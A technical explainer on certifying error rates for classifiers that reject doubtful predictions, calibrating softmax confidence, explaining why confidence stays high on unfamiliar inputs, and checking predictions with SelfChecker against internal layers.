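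Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy, using about 5,000 labelled images, a target error rate of 1% and a $\delta$ of 0.001. The resulting threshold met the target on another 5,000 images, accepting 78.6% of them with an error rate of 0.92%. They report an upper bound of 0.99% on the true error rate, which appears to be too low. Their figures imply 31 errors among about 3,900 accepted images in the labelled set. A rule with a true error rate of 1% would make that few errors about one time in nine, so the result cannot support 99.9% confidence in the bound. Their own formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, so the 1% target is not guaranteed.

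### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

A 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If twenty bounds each had an independent 5% chance of being too low, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was. The real figure is smaller because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same examples. But searching for the highest coverage tends to select thresholds that happened to have few errors in this sample, and their bounds are the most likely to be too low.

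The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of rules tested, and is valid however strongly their results depend on each other. Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration set size, so $\delta$ for each was 0.05/315, or 0.00016. One rule made 15 errors in 846 accepted predictions. The upper bound on its error rate was 4.03% with the correction and would have been 2.7% without it. With the corrected $\delta$, certifying a 5% error rate takes at least 171 accepted examples even if none are errors, so a rule calibrated on 250 examples can reject at most 79 of them.

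Other corrections are less conservative. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis to test and describe fixed-sequence testing. The user sets the order of the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, tests each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. The natural order runs from strict to lenient, but the strictest threshold is a bad place to start. If it accepts only 20 examples, the bound is about 14% even with no errors, so the first test fails and the procedure stops.

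Another approach is to split the labelled data, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does for a system that checks mathematical answers. The first part is used to pick a threshold by any method, and the second to compute a single bound at the full $\delta$. Splitting leaves less data for each step, so it helps most when there are many candidate thresholds.

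SGR's correction may have a gap. The published proof assumes each threshold is fixed, but the search chooses later thresholds based on earlier results. Choosing all the thresholds beforehand, as Gogulapati did, avoids this problem.

### What the guarantees assume

SGR and the corrected bounds assume that the calibration examples and the future inputs are independent draws from one population, and that the classifier and the score were fixed beforehand. Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the long-run error rate among accepted predictions is below the bound. The guarantee does not cover any individual prediction, and the error rate on a particular day can exceed the bound.

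Conformal methods offer a somewhat different guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bounds the chance that the next accepted prediction is wrong. A stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate, so the proof depends on how little the chosen threshold moves when a few examples change. Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than independence, but a new camera or a different mix of patients violates it too.

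### When the probability itself has to be right

Calibration matters most for thresholds based on costs, particularly when the costs differ from case to case. Suppose a manual check costs £5, and a wrong label costs £500 on a valuable item and £20 on a cheap one. Chow's rule then sets the threshold at 0.99 for the valuable item and 0.75 for the cheap one. With many different costs, a single threshold isn't enough, and the probabilities have to be accurate over the whole range.

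On a set of 1,000 images, Gogulapati's network had an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.981, which implies 19 errors, but it made 76. A budget based on these probabilities would underestimate the cost of errors by a factor of four.

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for miscalibrated confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues keep the network fixed, compute its logits for a held-out labelled set, and choose the temperature that minimizes the average $-\log p$ of the true class. Searching over this one number takes a fraction of a second. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, it reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix, raised the error to 25.5%. With a hundred classes, that method has about 10,000 parameters, and Guo and colleagues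 had only 5,000 images to fit them.

Because temperature scaling can also reorder predictions, anyone who uses it should fit the temperature first, on separate data, and choose the threshold afterwards.

### How well calibrated current classifiers are

Guo and colleagues found networks to be overconfident, but some newer ones are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six ImageNet classifiers and found that three pretrained on larger image collections (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but its calibration error was higher (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older transformer. Without temperature scaling, a fixed threshold of 0.9 would therefore reject too many of ConvNeXt's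 predictions, while it would accept too many from an overconfident network.

Temperature scaling is less dependable when the inputs change. Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images with noise, blur and other effects at five levels of severity. Corruption made the networks more confident relative to their accuracy, which partly offset the newer networks' underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence in advance, and at the two most severe levels it increased EVA's calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the calibration error under simulated cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

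The broadest evidence comes from *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, for which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes of scanner, location or population. Classifiers adapted from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. For single models, the method that most consistently improved calibration under shift was temperature scaling with unrelated images added to the calibration set, equal to about 10% of its size. Photographs of textures worked even for mammograms. Adding unrelated images often worsened calibration on familiar images, and it didn't help ensembles. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each member before averaging.

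Calibration error measured on ImageNet is weak evidence about a hospital's classifier, so medical images may need separate checks. When Hekler and colleagues adapted networks to four medical datasets, temperature scaling helped less on three of them. On the fourth, a set of skin images, corruption increased the calibration error of the newer networks as well.

### Mistakes and how they show

It is easy to tune on test data by accident, for example by comparing five scores on the test set and then reporting the best one's result from that same set. A warning sign is an observed error rate that only just meets the target and then rises on new data. When the threshold is set using a bound from separate data, the observed test error is usually below the target. Gogulapati's rule had a 5% target, a bound of 4.03% and an observed test error of 2.05%. Anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing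 the test result needs a new test set.

A target can also look impressive only because errors were rare to begin with, which a comparison with the error rate at full coverage would show. Gogulapati's network had an overall error rate of 7.08%, so accepting every test image would have met a 10% target. The certified rules for that target still rejected some images, because 81 errors in the 1,000 calibration images were too many to prove a rate below 10% at the corrected level. Rare errors also mean that most rejected predictions are right. If a network made only 70 errors in 10,000 images, rejecting 1,000 of them would send at least 930 correct predictions to reviewers.

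The error rate can also change after the threshold is set. The MSP threshold that accepted 90% of Gogulapati's test images let through 94% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones. If those two shares stayed the same while the overall error rate rose to 20%, the error rate among accepted predictions would rise from 3.1% to 9.6%. The AUROC would not change, so monitoring ranking quality would not reveal the increase.

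A bound computed on old data does not show whether the inputs have since changed. Class proportions can differ even between official benchmark splits, as Kalita and Singh (2026) found for a set of retinal scans in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*. A sudden change in coverage is a useful warning that needs no labels, but confident errors can also increase while coverage stays level. Labeling a random sample of recently accepted predictions and recomputing the bound checks for such errors directly. If a sample of 200 contains two errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.1%, so a system with a 2% limit needs a larger sample.

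## Why softmax confidence can be high on wrong or unfamiliar inputs

A threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can reject a misclassified or unfamiliar input only if the MSP is low, and several mechanisms can keep it high. Some arise in the softmax function or the final layer, so a different score on the penultimate features can avoid them. Others act earlier in the network and remove the information needed to detect the problem, so no score on those features can recover it.

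### Extrapolation far from the training data

Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the origin in almost any direction.

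Their theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations and average or max pooling. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within region $r$, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$z(x) = V^r x + a^r$$

The matrix $V^r$ has one row per class. The theorem requires that no $V^r$ has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ for which

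$$\lim_{t\to\infty} p_k(t\,x) = 1$$

The proof follows the ray from the origin through $x$. Every region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region can't return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate. Because no two rows are identical, for almost every direction of the ray one class's logit grows faster than all the others, and its lead grows without limit.

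If there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.2 per unit of distance, the confidence at distance $d$ is $1/(1+e^{-0.2d})$, which is 0.88 at distance 10, 0.98 at 20 and above 0.9999 at 50. A higher temperature only delays the rise. At $T=10$, the confidence reaches 0.88 at distance 100 instead of 10.

The softmax function alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, which use the same softmax but have logits that approach zero as inputs move away from the training examples. The networks then give each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$.

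Real images may never reach the distances at which the theorem applies. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so no valid image is further than $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, from an all-black one. The theorem does not establish where the last region begins, so it may be beyond that limit. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, add that multiplying an input by a large number is the obvious way to create an outlier in a two-dimensional diagram but an odd way to create an unfamiliar image. A handwritten digit with brighter pixels may still be familiar.

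Restricting pixel values to the valid range does not prevent overconfidence, however. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for an MNIST one. They then cut the pixel values back to the valid range, and on each of four datasets the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. These images are valid but strange, because multiplying a noise image by 8.1 pushes almost 90% of its values above the maximum, and cutting them back sets them all to full brightness.

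Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give near-uniform probabilities on noise, including noise that an optimiser had altered to raise the confidence. For CIFAR-10, the mean confidence on altered noise fell from 1.00 to 0.11, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers rose from 0.85 to 0.98. But for CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other kinds of animals and objects, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852. Unfamiliar photographs must therefore get high confidence for some reason that training on noise does not address.

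### Directions that the logits ignore

The final layer computes the logits as $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the vector of penultimate features. In Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network, $W$ has ten rows and 512 columns. Ten weighted sums can respond to at most ten independent directions in feature space, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on any logit. Adding the same amount to all ten logits also leaves the softmax output unchanged, so at least 503 independent directions have no effect on the softmax probabilities.

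Suppose a network has three features and two classes, and the logits are the first two features. Inputs with features (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 40) both get logits of 3 and 0 and an MSP of 0.95. If the third feature was never above 1 in the training data, the second input is clearly unusual, but its MSP and energy score are the same as the first input's.

Such directions matter only if unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones along them. Ray and Srivastava cite Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) as some evidence that they do. That paper studied a score that detects anomalies well using distances between features, and traced its advantage to information that is not useful for classification.

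### Different inputs with the same features

A feature-based check can detect a difference between inputs that the final layer ignores, but only if their features differ. A network is not a one-to-one function, so an unfamiliar image and a familiar one can produce the same penultimate features. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap. When the overlap is complete, every score computed from those features is identical for the two images, including the MSP, a distance or the output of another trained network. The two images may still have different features in earlier layers.

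Learning to classify can make the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Training a network to separate cats from dogs doesn't push it to keep information irrelevant to that task, even if that information would show that an object is a fox. In one of Pearce and colleagues' examples, a network trained on some of the clothing classes in Fashion MNIST confused ankle boots with handwritten digits.

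Confident errors also occur on familiar kinds of input. *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) describes a language model that tags biomarkers in clinical notes. The model tagged "ER" as a biomarker with a probability of 0.999 in a note about a patient with chest pain, where it meant the emergency room. In notes about breast cancer, "ER" can mean the oestrogen receptor, which is a biomarker. The model may have made this error because the features for this token depended too much on the abbreviation and too little on the sentence.

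The outputs for the neighbouring words did differ between the two notes. In the cancer note, the word "positive" after "ER" had a probability of about 0.05 of belonging to a biomarker, while in the other note none of the neighbouring words had any. Jiwani and colleagues trained a decision tree on such patterns and report that it removed 50% to 90% of false positives across several clinical models. Their check uses only softmax outputs, but it uses those for the whole passage instead of one word.

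### Saturation

In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17. Gaps of 20 and 60 therefore produce the same score, so a threshold can't separate the two predictions.

Unlike feature overlap, saturation is easy to fix, because the logits still differ. Dividing the logits by ten before the softmax reduces the gaps to 2 and 6 and the scores to 0.88 and 0.998. As with any change of temperature, the new ranking is worth checking on labelled data.

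### Probabilities that must add up to one

The probabilities of the $K$ known classes sum to 1, so the MSP can't fall below $1/K$, its value when all the logits are equal. An unfamiliar object gets a low MSP only if several classes fit it about equally well. If it resembles one class a little and the others not at all, the MSP is high. For example, logits of −3, −6 and −6 give an MSP of 0.91 because the top logit is 3 higher than the others.

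Inhibited Softmax (Możejko et al., 2018, as described by Jiwani et al.) adds a constant input to the softmax to represent the network's uncertainty. If that input is a fourth logit fixed at 0, the top class in the example gets a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.91. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the fourth logit only lowers the MSP from 0.84 to 0.83. The constant has to be part of the training loss, because ordinary training leaves the average level of the logits arbitrary.

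A low MSP can also mean either that a familiar input is ambiguous or that the input is unfamiliar. A blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7 should get about 0.5 for each, and an unfamiliar object may get the same probabilities. If 5% of familiar images are this ambiguous, a threshold that accepts more than 95% of familiar images has to be near 0.5, so it will also accept every OOD image with an MSP of 0.6.

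### Why the score still works

Pearce and colleagues point out that, despite these mechanisms, simple softmax scores such as the MSP reach an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 across published OOD detection benchmarks, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute the success of softmax scores to two effects of ordinary training.

One effect is on the final layer's weights. Each class has a weight vector $w_k$, and if the constants $b$ are zero, its logit is

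$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the weight vector and the features. Pearce and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the training loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length and are spread as evenly as possible, with the features of each class in a tight cluster along its own vector. The cosine of the angle between any two vectors is then $-1/(K-1)$, which means 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. The trained networks that they measured came fairly close to this arrangement, although the vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, were closer together.

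Spreading the final-layer weights evenly leaves more room between the clusters, where confidence is low. To test whether this matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on images of three handwritten digits, with the final-layer weights fixed in various arrangements. Every version classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but only evenly spread weights and learned weights gave a high AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing.

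The other effect is that a deep network filters its input. Its later layers respond to the patterns that distinguish the training classes. Unfamiliar images usually contain fewer of these patterns, so the features are weaker and $\|h\|$ is smaller. The patterns that do occur tend to appear in unusual combinations, which match no weight vector closely. Pearce and colleagues combine both effects in an approximate formula:

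$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\|h\|\left(\cos\theta_{\max}+\frac{1}{K-1}\right)}}$$

Here $\theta_{\max}$ belongs to the best-matching class. The formula assumes perfectly even weights and an equally poor match with all the other classes, so it is an aid to intuition and not a way to compute the score. For ten classes it gives these values:

| Feature length $\lVert h\rVert$ | Best cosine | Approximate MSP |
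|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.99996 |

If the first row is a typical familiar image, the MSP drops to 0.70 for an unfamiliar one with weaker features and a poorer match. In the last row, the match is just as poor, but the features are four times as long, which raises the MSP above that of the familiar image. Scaling up an input has this effect, so the filtering does not protect against Hein and colleagues' examples.

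Pearce and colleagues also looked for the filtering effect directly. They shrank handwritten digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The most confident patterns for each class looked noisy but had features resembling that class's digit. This supports the idea of a filter, but the evidence relies on visual judgement, and random patterns are much less like digits than some other unfamiliar inputs, such as handwritten letters.

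### Which failure costs the most

To compare the causes of failure, Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on five image datasets and used the other four each time as OOD inputs. They computed several scores for the same networks and attributed the differences in AUROC to particular causes:

- Dividing the logits by ten before computing the entropy removes saturation, so any gain over the ordinary entropy measures the cost of saturation.
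- A density score estimates how common an image's penultimate features are in the training data. Its gain over the entropy measures the cost of extrapolation and of confusing unfamiliar images with ambiguous ones.
- The remaining distance to a perfect AUROC of 1 counts as feature overlap.

| Training data | MSP | Entropy | Density score | Cost of extrapolation and ambiguity | Cost of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
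| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.874 | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.907 | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.854 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.786 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

Saturation did no measurable harm in these networks. Overlap did the most harm on average, although a misprint in the published table obscures this by giving 0.7% instead of 10.7% for CIFAR-10. On the two simplest datasets, extrapolation and ambiguity did more harm than overlap, but on CIFAR-100, where the network was only 72% accurate, overlap did almost nine times as much harm as they did.

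The method probably overestimates the effect of overlap, because it counts every unfamiliar image that the density score misses, whatever the reason. Pearce and colleagues tuned the density estimate carefully, but a better one might have found differences in the same features. Even so, the density score, which uses the penultimate features, closed a little over a third of the gap between the entropy and perfect detection.

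All of these OOD images came from unrelated datasets, and the training sets contained few ambiguous images. Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may be less effective on other kinds of OOD input. Their results don't cover calibration or adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause errors.

Most of the problem seemed to disappear when Pearce and colleagues repeated the test with an EfficientNet-B1, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They adapted it to five datasets of satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers and bean leaves. The average AUROC was 0.990 for the MSP and 1.000, after rounding, for the density score. They suggest that pretraining gives a network more varied features, so that fewer unfamiliar images overlap with familiar ones. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from pretraining, because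 the datasets also changed, and a satellite image is easy to tell from a flower.

### How training changes the score

Label smoothing, a common training method, can make a classifier more accurate but its MSP less reliable. It mixes a share $\alpha$ of the uniform distribution into the usual targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

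Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks that differed only in the smoothing level $\alpha$. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks had to classify every input. But it made the results worse when Xia and colleagues used the MSP to reject doubtful predictions. At a target error rate of 1% among accepted predictions, the smoothed networks' coverage was close to zero.

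The damage was greater under covariate shift. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 drawings of the same classes and accepted the tenth of the predictions with the highest MSP:

| Smoothing $\alpha$ | Drawings accepted (ResNet-50) | Error rate on accepted drawings (ResNet-50) | Overall error rate (ResNet-50) | Overall error rate (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
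| 0 | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Even the mildest smoothing nearly tripled the ResNet-50's error rate among accepted predictions. In a street scene from Cityscapes, a smoothed network and an ordinary one both labelled part of the pavement as road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident. The effect also appeared in smaller tests on film reviews and, more weakly, on tables of customer data.

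If a network matched its targets perfectly, smoothing would lower the top probabilities without changing their order. Xia and colleagues explain the change in order by looking at how training adjusts each logit. If $q_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for a given input, label smoothing adds this term to the gradient for that class's logit:

$$\alpha q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient. The second part of the term raises all logits equally, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The first part pushes each logit down in proportion to the true probability of its class. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the downward push on the top logit is 0.095 if the prediction has a 95% chance of being right, but only 0.04 if it has a 40% chance. When two predictions have the same confidence, training therefore lowers the confidence of the one more likely to be right by more.

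Measurements on test images fit this explanation. In the smoothed network, wrong predictions tended to have a higher top logit than right predictions with the same MSP. The ordinary network showed little difference.

This also helps to explain why Cattelan and Silva's maximum normalised logit improves some networks and not others. Suppose the top two logits are 12 and 10 for one image and 22 and 20 for another, and the other 998 are close to zero. The MSP is about 0.88 for both. The normalised score with $p=5$ is 0.93 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so it ranks the second image, which has the larger top logit, lower. In a smoothed network, that image is more likely to be misclassified. Xia and colleagues found that normalisation repaired most of the damage in smoothed networks and made little difference to ordinary ones. Anyone using a ready-made ImageNet classifier should therefore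 check whether it was trained with label smoothing, although published descriptions don't always mention it.

Training methods affect OOD detection too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 56 versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 21 detection methods and eight OOD datasets. Among versions up to the standard accuracy of 76.19%, more accurate networks were generally better at OOD detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, so a more accurate network can't be assumed to detect unfamiliar inputs better, though the correlation is too weak to conclude that accuracy harms detection.

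Some of the most accurate versions used mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels, or CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that such strong regularisation compressed the features and narrowed the range of the top logits, so familiar and OOD images overlapped more. Xia and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues in which mixup could also make right and wrong predictions harder to separate.

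Krumpl and colleagues conclude that methods using richer internal information cope better with different training methods, but their results for individual methods are mixed. ReAct and SCALE, which both modify the network's internal activations, were among the methods that declined most at high accuracy. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, and GEN, which needs only the softmax probabilities, hardly declined.

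## Checking a prediction against the network's internal layers

A misclassified image can have almost the same penultimate-layer features as a correctly classified one and still differ from it in earlier layers. Self-checking looks for such differences by finding which class each layer's features most resemble. It raises an alarm if too many layers indicate a class other than the predicted one. A widely cited example is SelfChecker, introduced in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021).

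### Right answers that later layers lose

SelfChecker builds on a finding by Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) that a network's prediction can be correct at an internal layer but wrong at the final one, which they call overthinking.

Xiao and colleagues describe a small network with three convolutional layers that classifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. The first layer's features are most like those of a 1, but the next two layers' features are most like those of a 6. The network classifies a handwritten 3 correctly, although only the first two layers' features are most like those of a 3, and the third layer's are most like those of a 2.

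Layers also disagree with correct predictions, as the handwritten 3 shows, so disagreement is useful only if it is more common when the prediction is wrong. Xiao and colleagues measured the rank correlation between agreement and correctness, and the p-value was at most $3 \times 10^{-26}$ for every network and dataset. The link is therefore real, but it may be weak, because with 10,000 images a correlation of about 0.11 would produce a p-value that small.

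### How SelfChecker works

SelfChecker leaves the classifier unchanged. It needs the training images, a separate labelled validation set and access to every layer.

For each layer and class, it first estimates how the features of the training images in that class are distributed. It averages each channel of a convolutional layer into one number and drops features that hardly vary. It then uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each training example and averages the curves. For a single feature with training values $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the density at $x$ is

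$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m} K\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the bell curve and $h$ is the bandwidth, which sets its width. Suppose the feature has values of 1, 2 and 3 for three training images of cats, and 6, 7 and 8 for three of dogs. With a bandwidth of 1, a new image with a value of 4 has a density of 0.100 for cats and 0.020 for dogs.

The class with the highest density, here "cat", is the layer's inferred class. SelfChecker then discards the densities, so a value of 40 would still give "dog", even though it is far from the values of all the training images. Like a softmax classifier, this step assigns every input to one of the known classes, even an input that belongs to none of them.

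Some layers are misleading, so SelfChecker searches for the most useful ones. It takes all the validation images that the network assigned to a particular class and tries every possible combination of layers on them. A combination raises an alarm when at least half of its layers have an inferred class that differs from the prediction. SelfChecker keeps the combination with the highest F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

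Here $TP$ is the number of wrong predictions that raise an alarm, $FP$ is the number of correct predictions that do, and $FN$ is the number of wrong predictions that don't. The search runs separately for each predicted class, so the layers that check a "cat" prediction may differ from those that check a "dog" prediction.

A 20-layer network has more than a million combinations of layers. The CIFAR-100 validation set has only 100 images per class, so the best-scoring combination may come out ahead partly by luck, as may a threshold chosen from many candidates. Xiao and colleagues measured the results on separate test images, so this luck doesn't inflate the figures they report.

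When a new image arrives, SelfChecker looks up the layers for the predicted class and takes their majority vote. It then uses a second vote to decide whether to keep the alarm. In this vote, each class that might be the true one has its own set of layers, which SelfChecker also chose using the validation images. A class's score is the share of its layers that infer it, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on how often that class was the true one in similar validation cases and how accurately its layers identified it.

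For example, suppose the network predicts a 1, the majority vote raises an alarm, and the weights are 0.32 for a true 1 and 0.60 for a true 7. If all the layers for 1 infer a 1, and half the layers for 7 infer a 7, the scores are 0.32 and 0.30. The 1 has the higher score, so SelfChecker cancels the alarm. If the 7 had scored higher, SelfChecker would have kept the alarm and offered 7 as an alternative prediction. The second vote can also raise an alarm that the majority vote missed.

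The second vote removes mostly false alarms. For a ResNet-20 trained on Fashion MNIST, it cut false alarms from 323 to 91 and true alarms from 402 to 376.

### Dissector, ConfidNet and SelfOracle

Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with three other checks, including Dissector (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020). Dissector also uses internal layers, but it trains an extra classifier on each of several layers. It measures how strongly each classifier supports the network's final prediction and combines the results, giving later layers more weight. The published description doesn't explain how to build these classifiers, so Xiao and colleagues had to design their own. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, a 2022 extension of their work, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues say that their version came close to Dissector's published AUROC values, but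 that results may depend on the classifiers' design.

ConfidNet (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) adds a second network that estimates the softmax probability of the true class. If a classifier gives a wrong class 0.90 and the right one 0.08, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.90 but the true-class probability is 0.08. The low value would be a strong warning of the error, but the true class is unknown in deployment, so ConfidNet predicts the value from the classifier's high-level features. It learns this from the training images, on which a well-trained classifier makes few errors. Xiao and colleagues think it overfits for this reason, although they also report that it outperforms Trust Score, an earlier check based on nearest neighbours.

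SelfOracle (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. It doesn't use the classifier's features. It is meant to warn a self-driving car about unfamiliar road conditions in a video stream. A misclassified photograph of a cat may be otherwise ordinary, so there is little reason to expect SelfOracle to detect it.

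### The experiment

The tests covered ten classifiers. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-layer convolutional network (ConvNet), a VGG-16 and a ResNet-20 on various combinations of MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For Dissector and ConfidNet, they chose the thresholds with the highest F1 on the validation set. The averages over the ten classifiers were:

| Check | Wrong predictions flagged | Right predictions flagged | F1 | Time per input |
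|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.56% | 2.04% | 68.07% | 34.98 ms |
| ConfidNet | 54.30% | 4.00% | 59.30% | 1.12 ms |
| Dissector | 60.13% | 7.72% | 57.83% | 50.47 ms |
| SelfOracle | 10.65% | 5.31% | 10.25% | 1.37 ms |

SelfChecker and Dissector found almost the same share of errors, but Dissector wrongly flagged nearly four times as many correct predictions as SelfChecker. SelfOracle flagged errors only about twice as often as it flagged correct predictions. ConfidNet was about thirty times as fast as SelfChecker.

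The internal layers may not explain all of SelfChecker's advantage. For the VGG-16 on Fashion MNIST, a simple majority vote over all the layers had an F1 of 39.3%, lower than Dissector's 46.0% and ConfidNet's 54.9%. Using only selected layers raised the F1 to 49.9%, and the complete method reached 58.7%. SelfChecker gained its lead by fitting its choice of layers and its weights to thousands of labelled validation images, including the network's errors on them. ConfidNet used those images only to choose a threshold. If ConfidNet had learned from the same errors, the gap might have been smaller.

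Xiao and colleagues also tested two self-driving networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, which predict a steering angle instead of a class. SelfChecker has no inferred classes to compare for these networks, so it uses a different check from the one for classifiers. It raises an alarm when the density of a layer's features is unusually low, which means that the input is unlike the training data. On DAVE-2 it detected 99% of the anomalies, compared with 77% for SelfOracle, but it also flagged more normal cases (9.4% against 7.3%). On Chauffeur it detected 93% against 81%, with slightly fewer false alarms.

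### A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100

The ResNet-20 for CIFAR-100 classified 6,952 of 10,000 test images correctly. SelfChecker's alarms divided them as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 2,468 | 580 | 3,048 |
| Right predictions | 493 | 6,459 | 6,952 |
| Total | 2,961 | 7,039 | 10,000 |

If a system rejected every prediction that triggered an alarm, it would accept 7,039 predictions, or 70% of the total, and 580 of those would be wrong. Its error rate would fall from 30.5% to 8.2%. A perfect check that accepted the same number of predictions would leave 87 errors, or 1.2%.

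The alternative predictions were much less useful than the alarms. When Xiao and colleagues replaced each flagged prediction with SelfChecker's alternative, accuracy fell from 69.52% to 68.85%. An alternative always differs from the original prediction, so each of the 493 false alarms turned a right answer into a wrong one. There were 67 fewer correct predictions overall, so the alternatives corrected 426 of the 2,468 flagged errors, or 17%. It would be better to pass flagged images to a person than to relabel them automatically. On the datasets with ten classes, the alternatives raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points.

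### The missing softmax baseline

Xiao and colleagues motivate SelfChecker by arguing that softmax confidence is unreliable. They found that 75% of a VGG-16's errors on CIFAR-10 had an MSP above 0.7, and 63% had one above 0.8. These figures are evidence of poor calibration, but they cover only errors, so they can't be used to judge how well MSP ranks errors below correct predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network had a mean MSP of 80% on its errors, yet its MSP still separated them from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.93.

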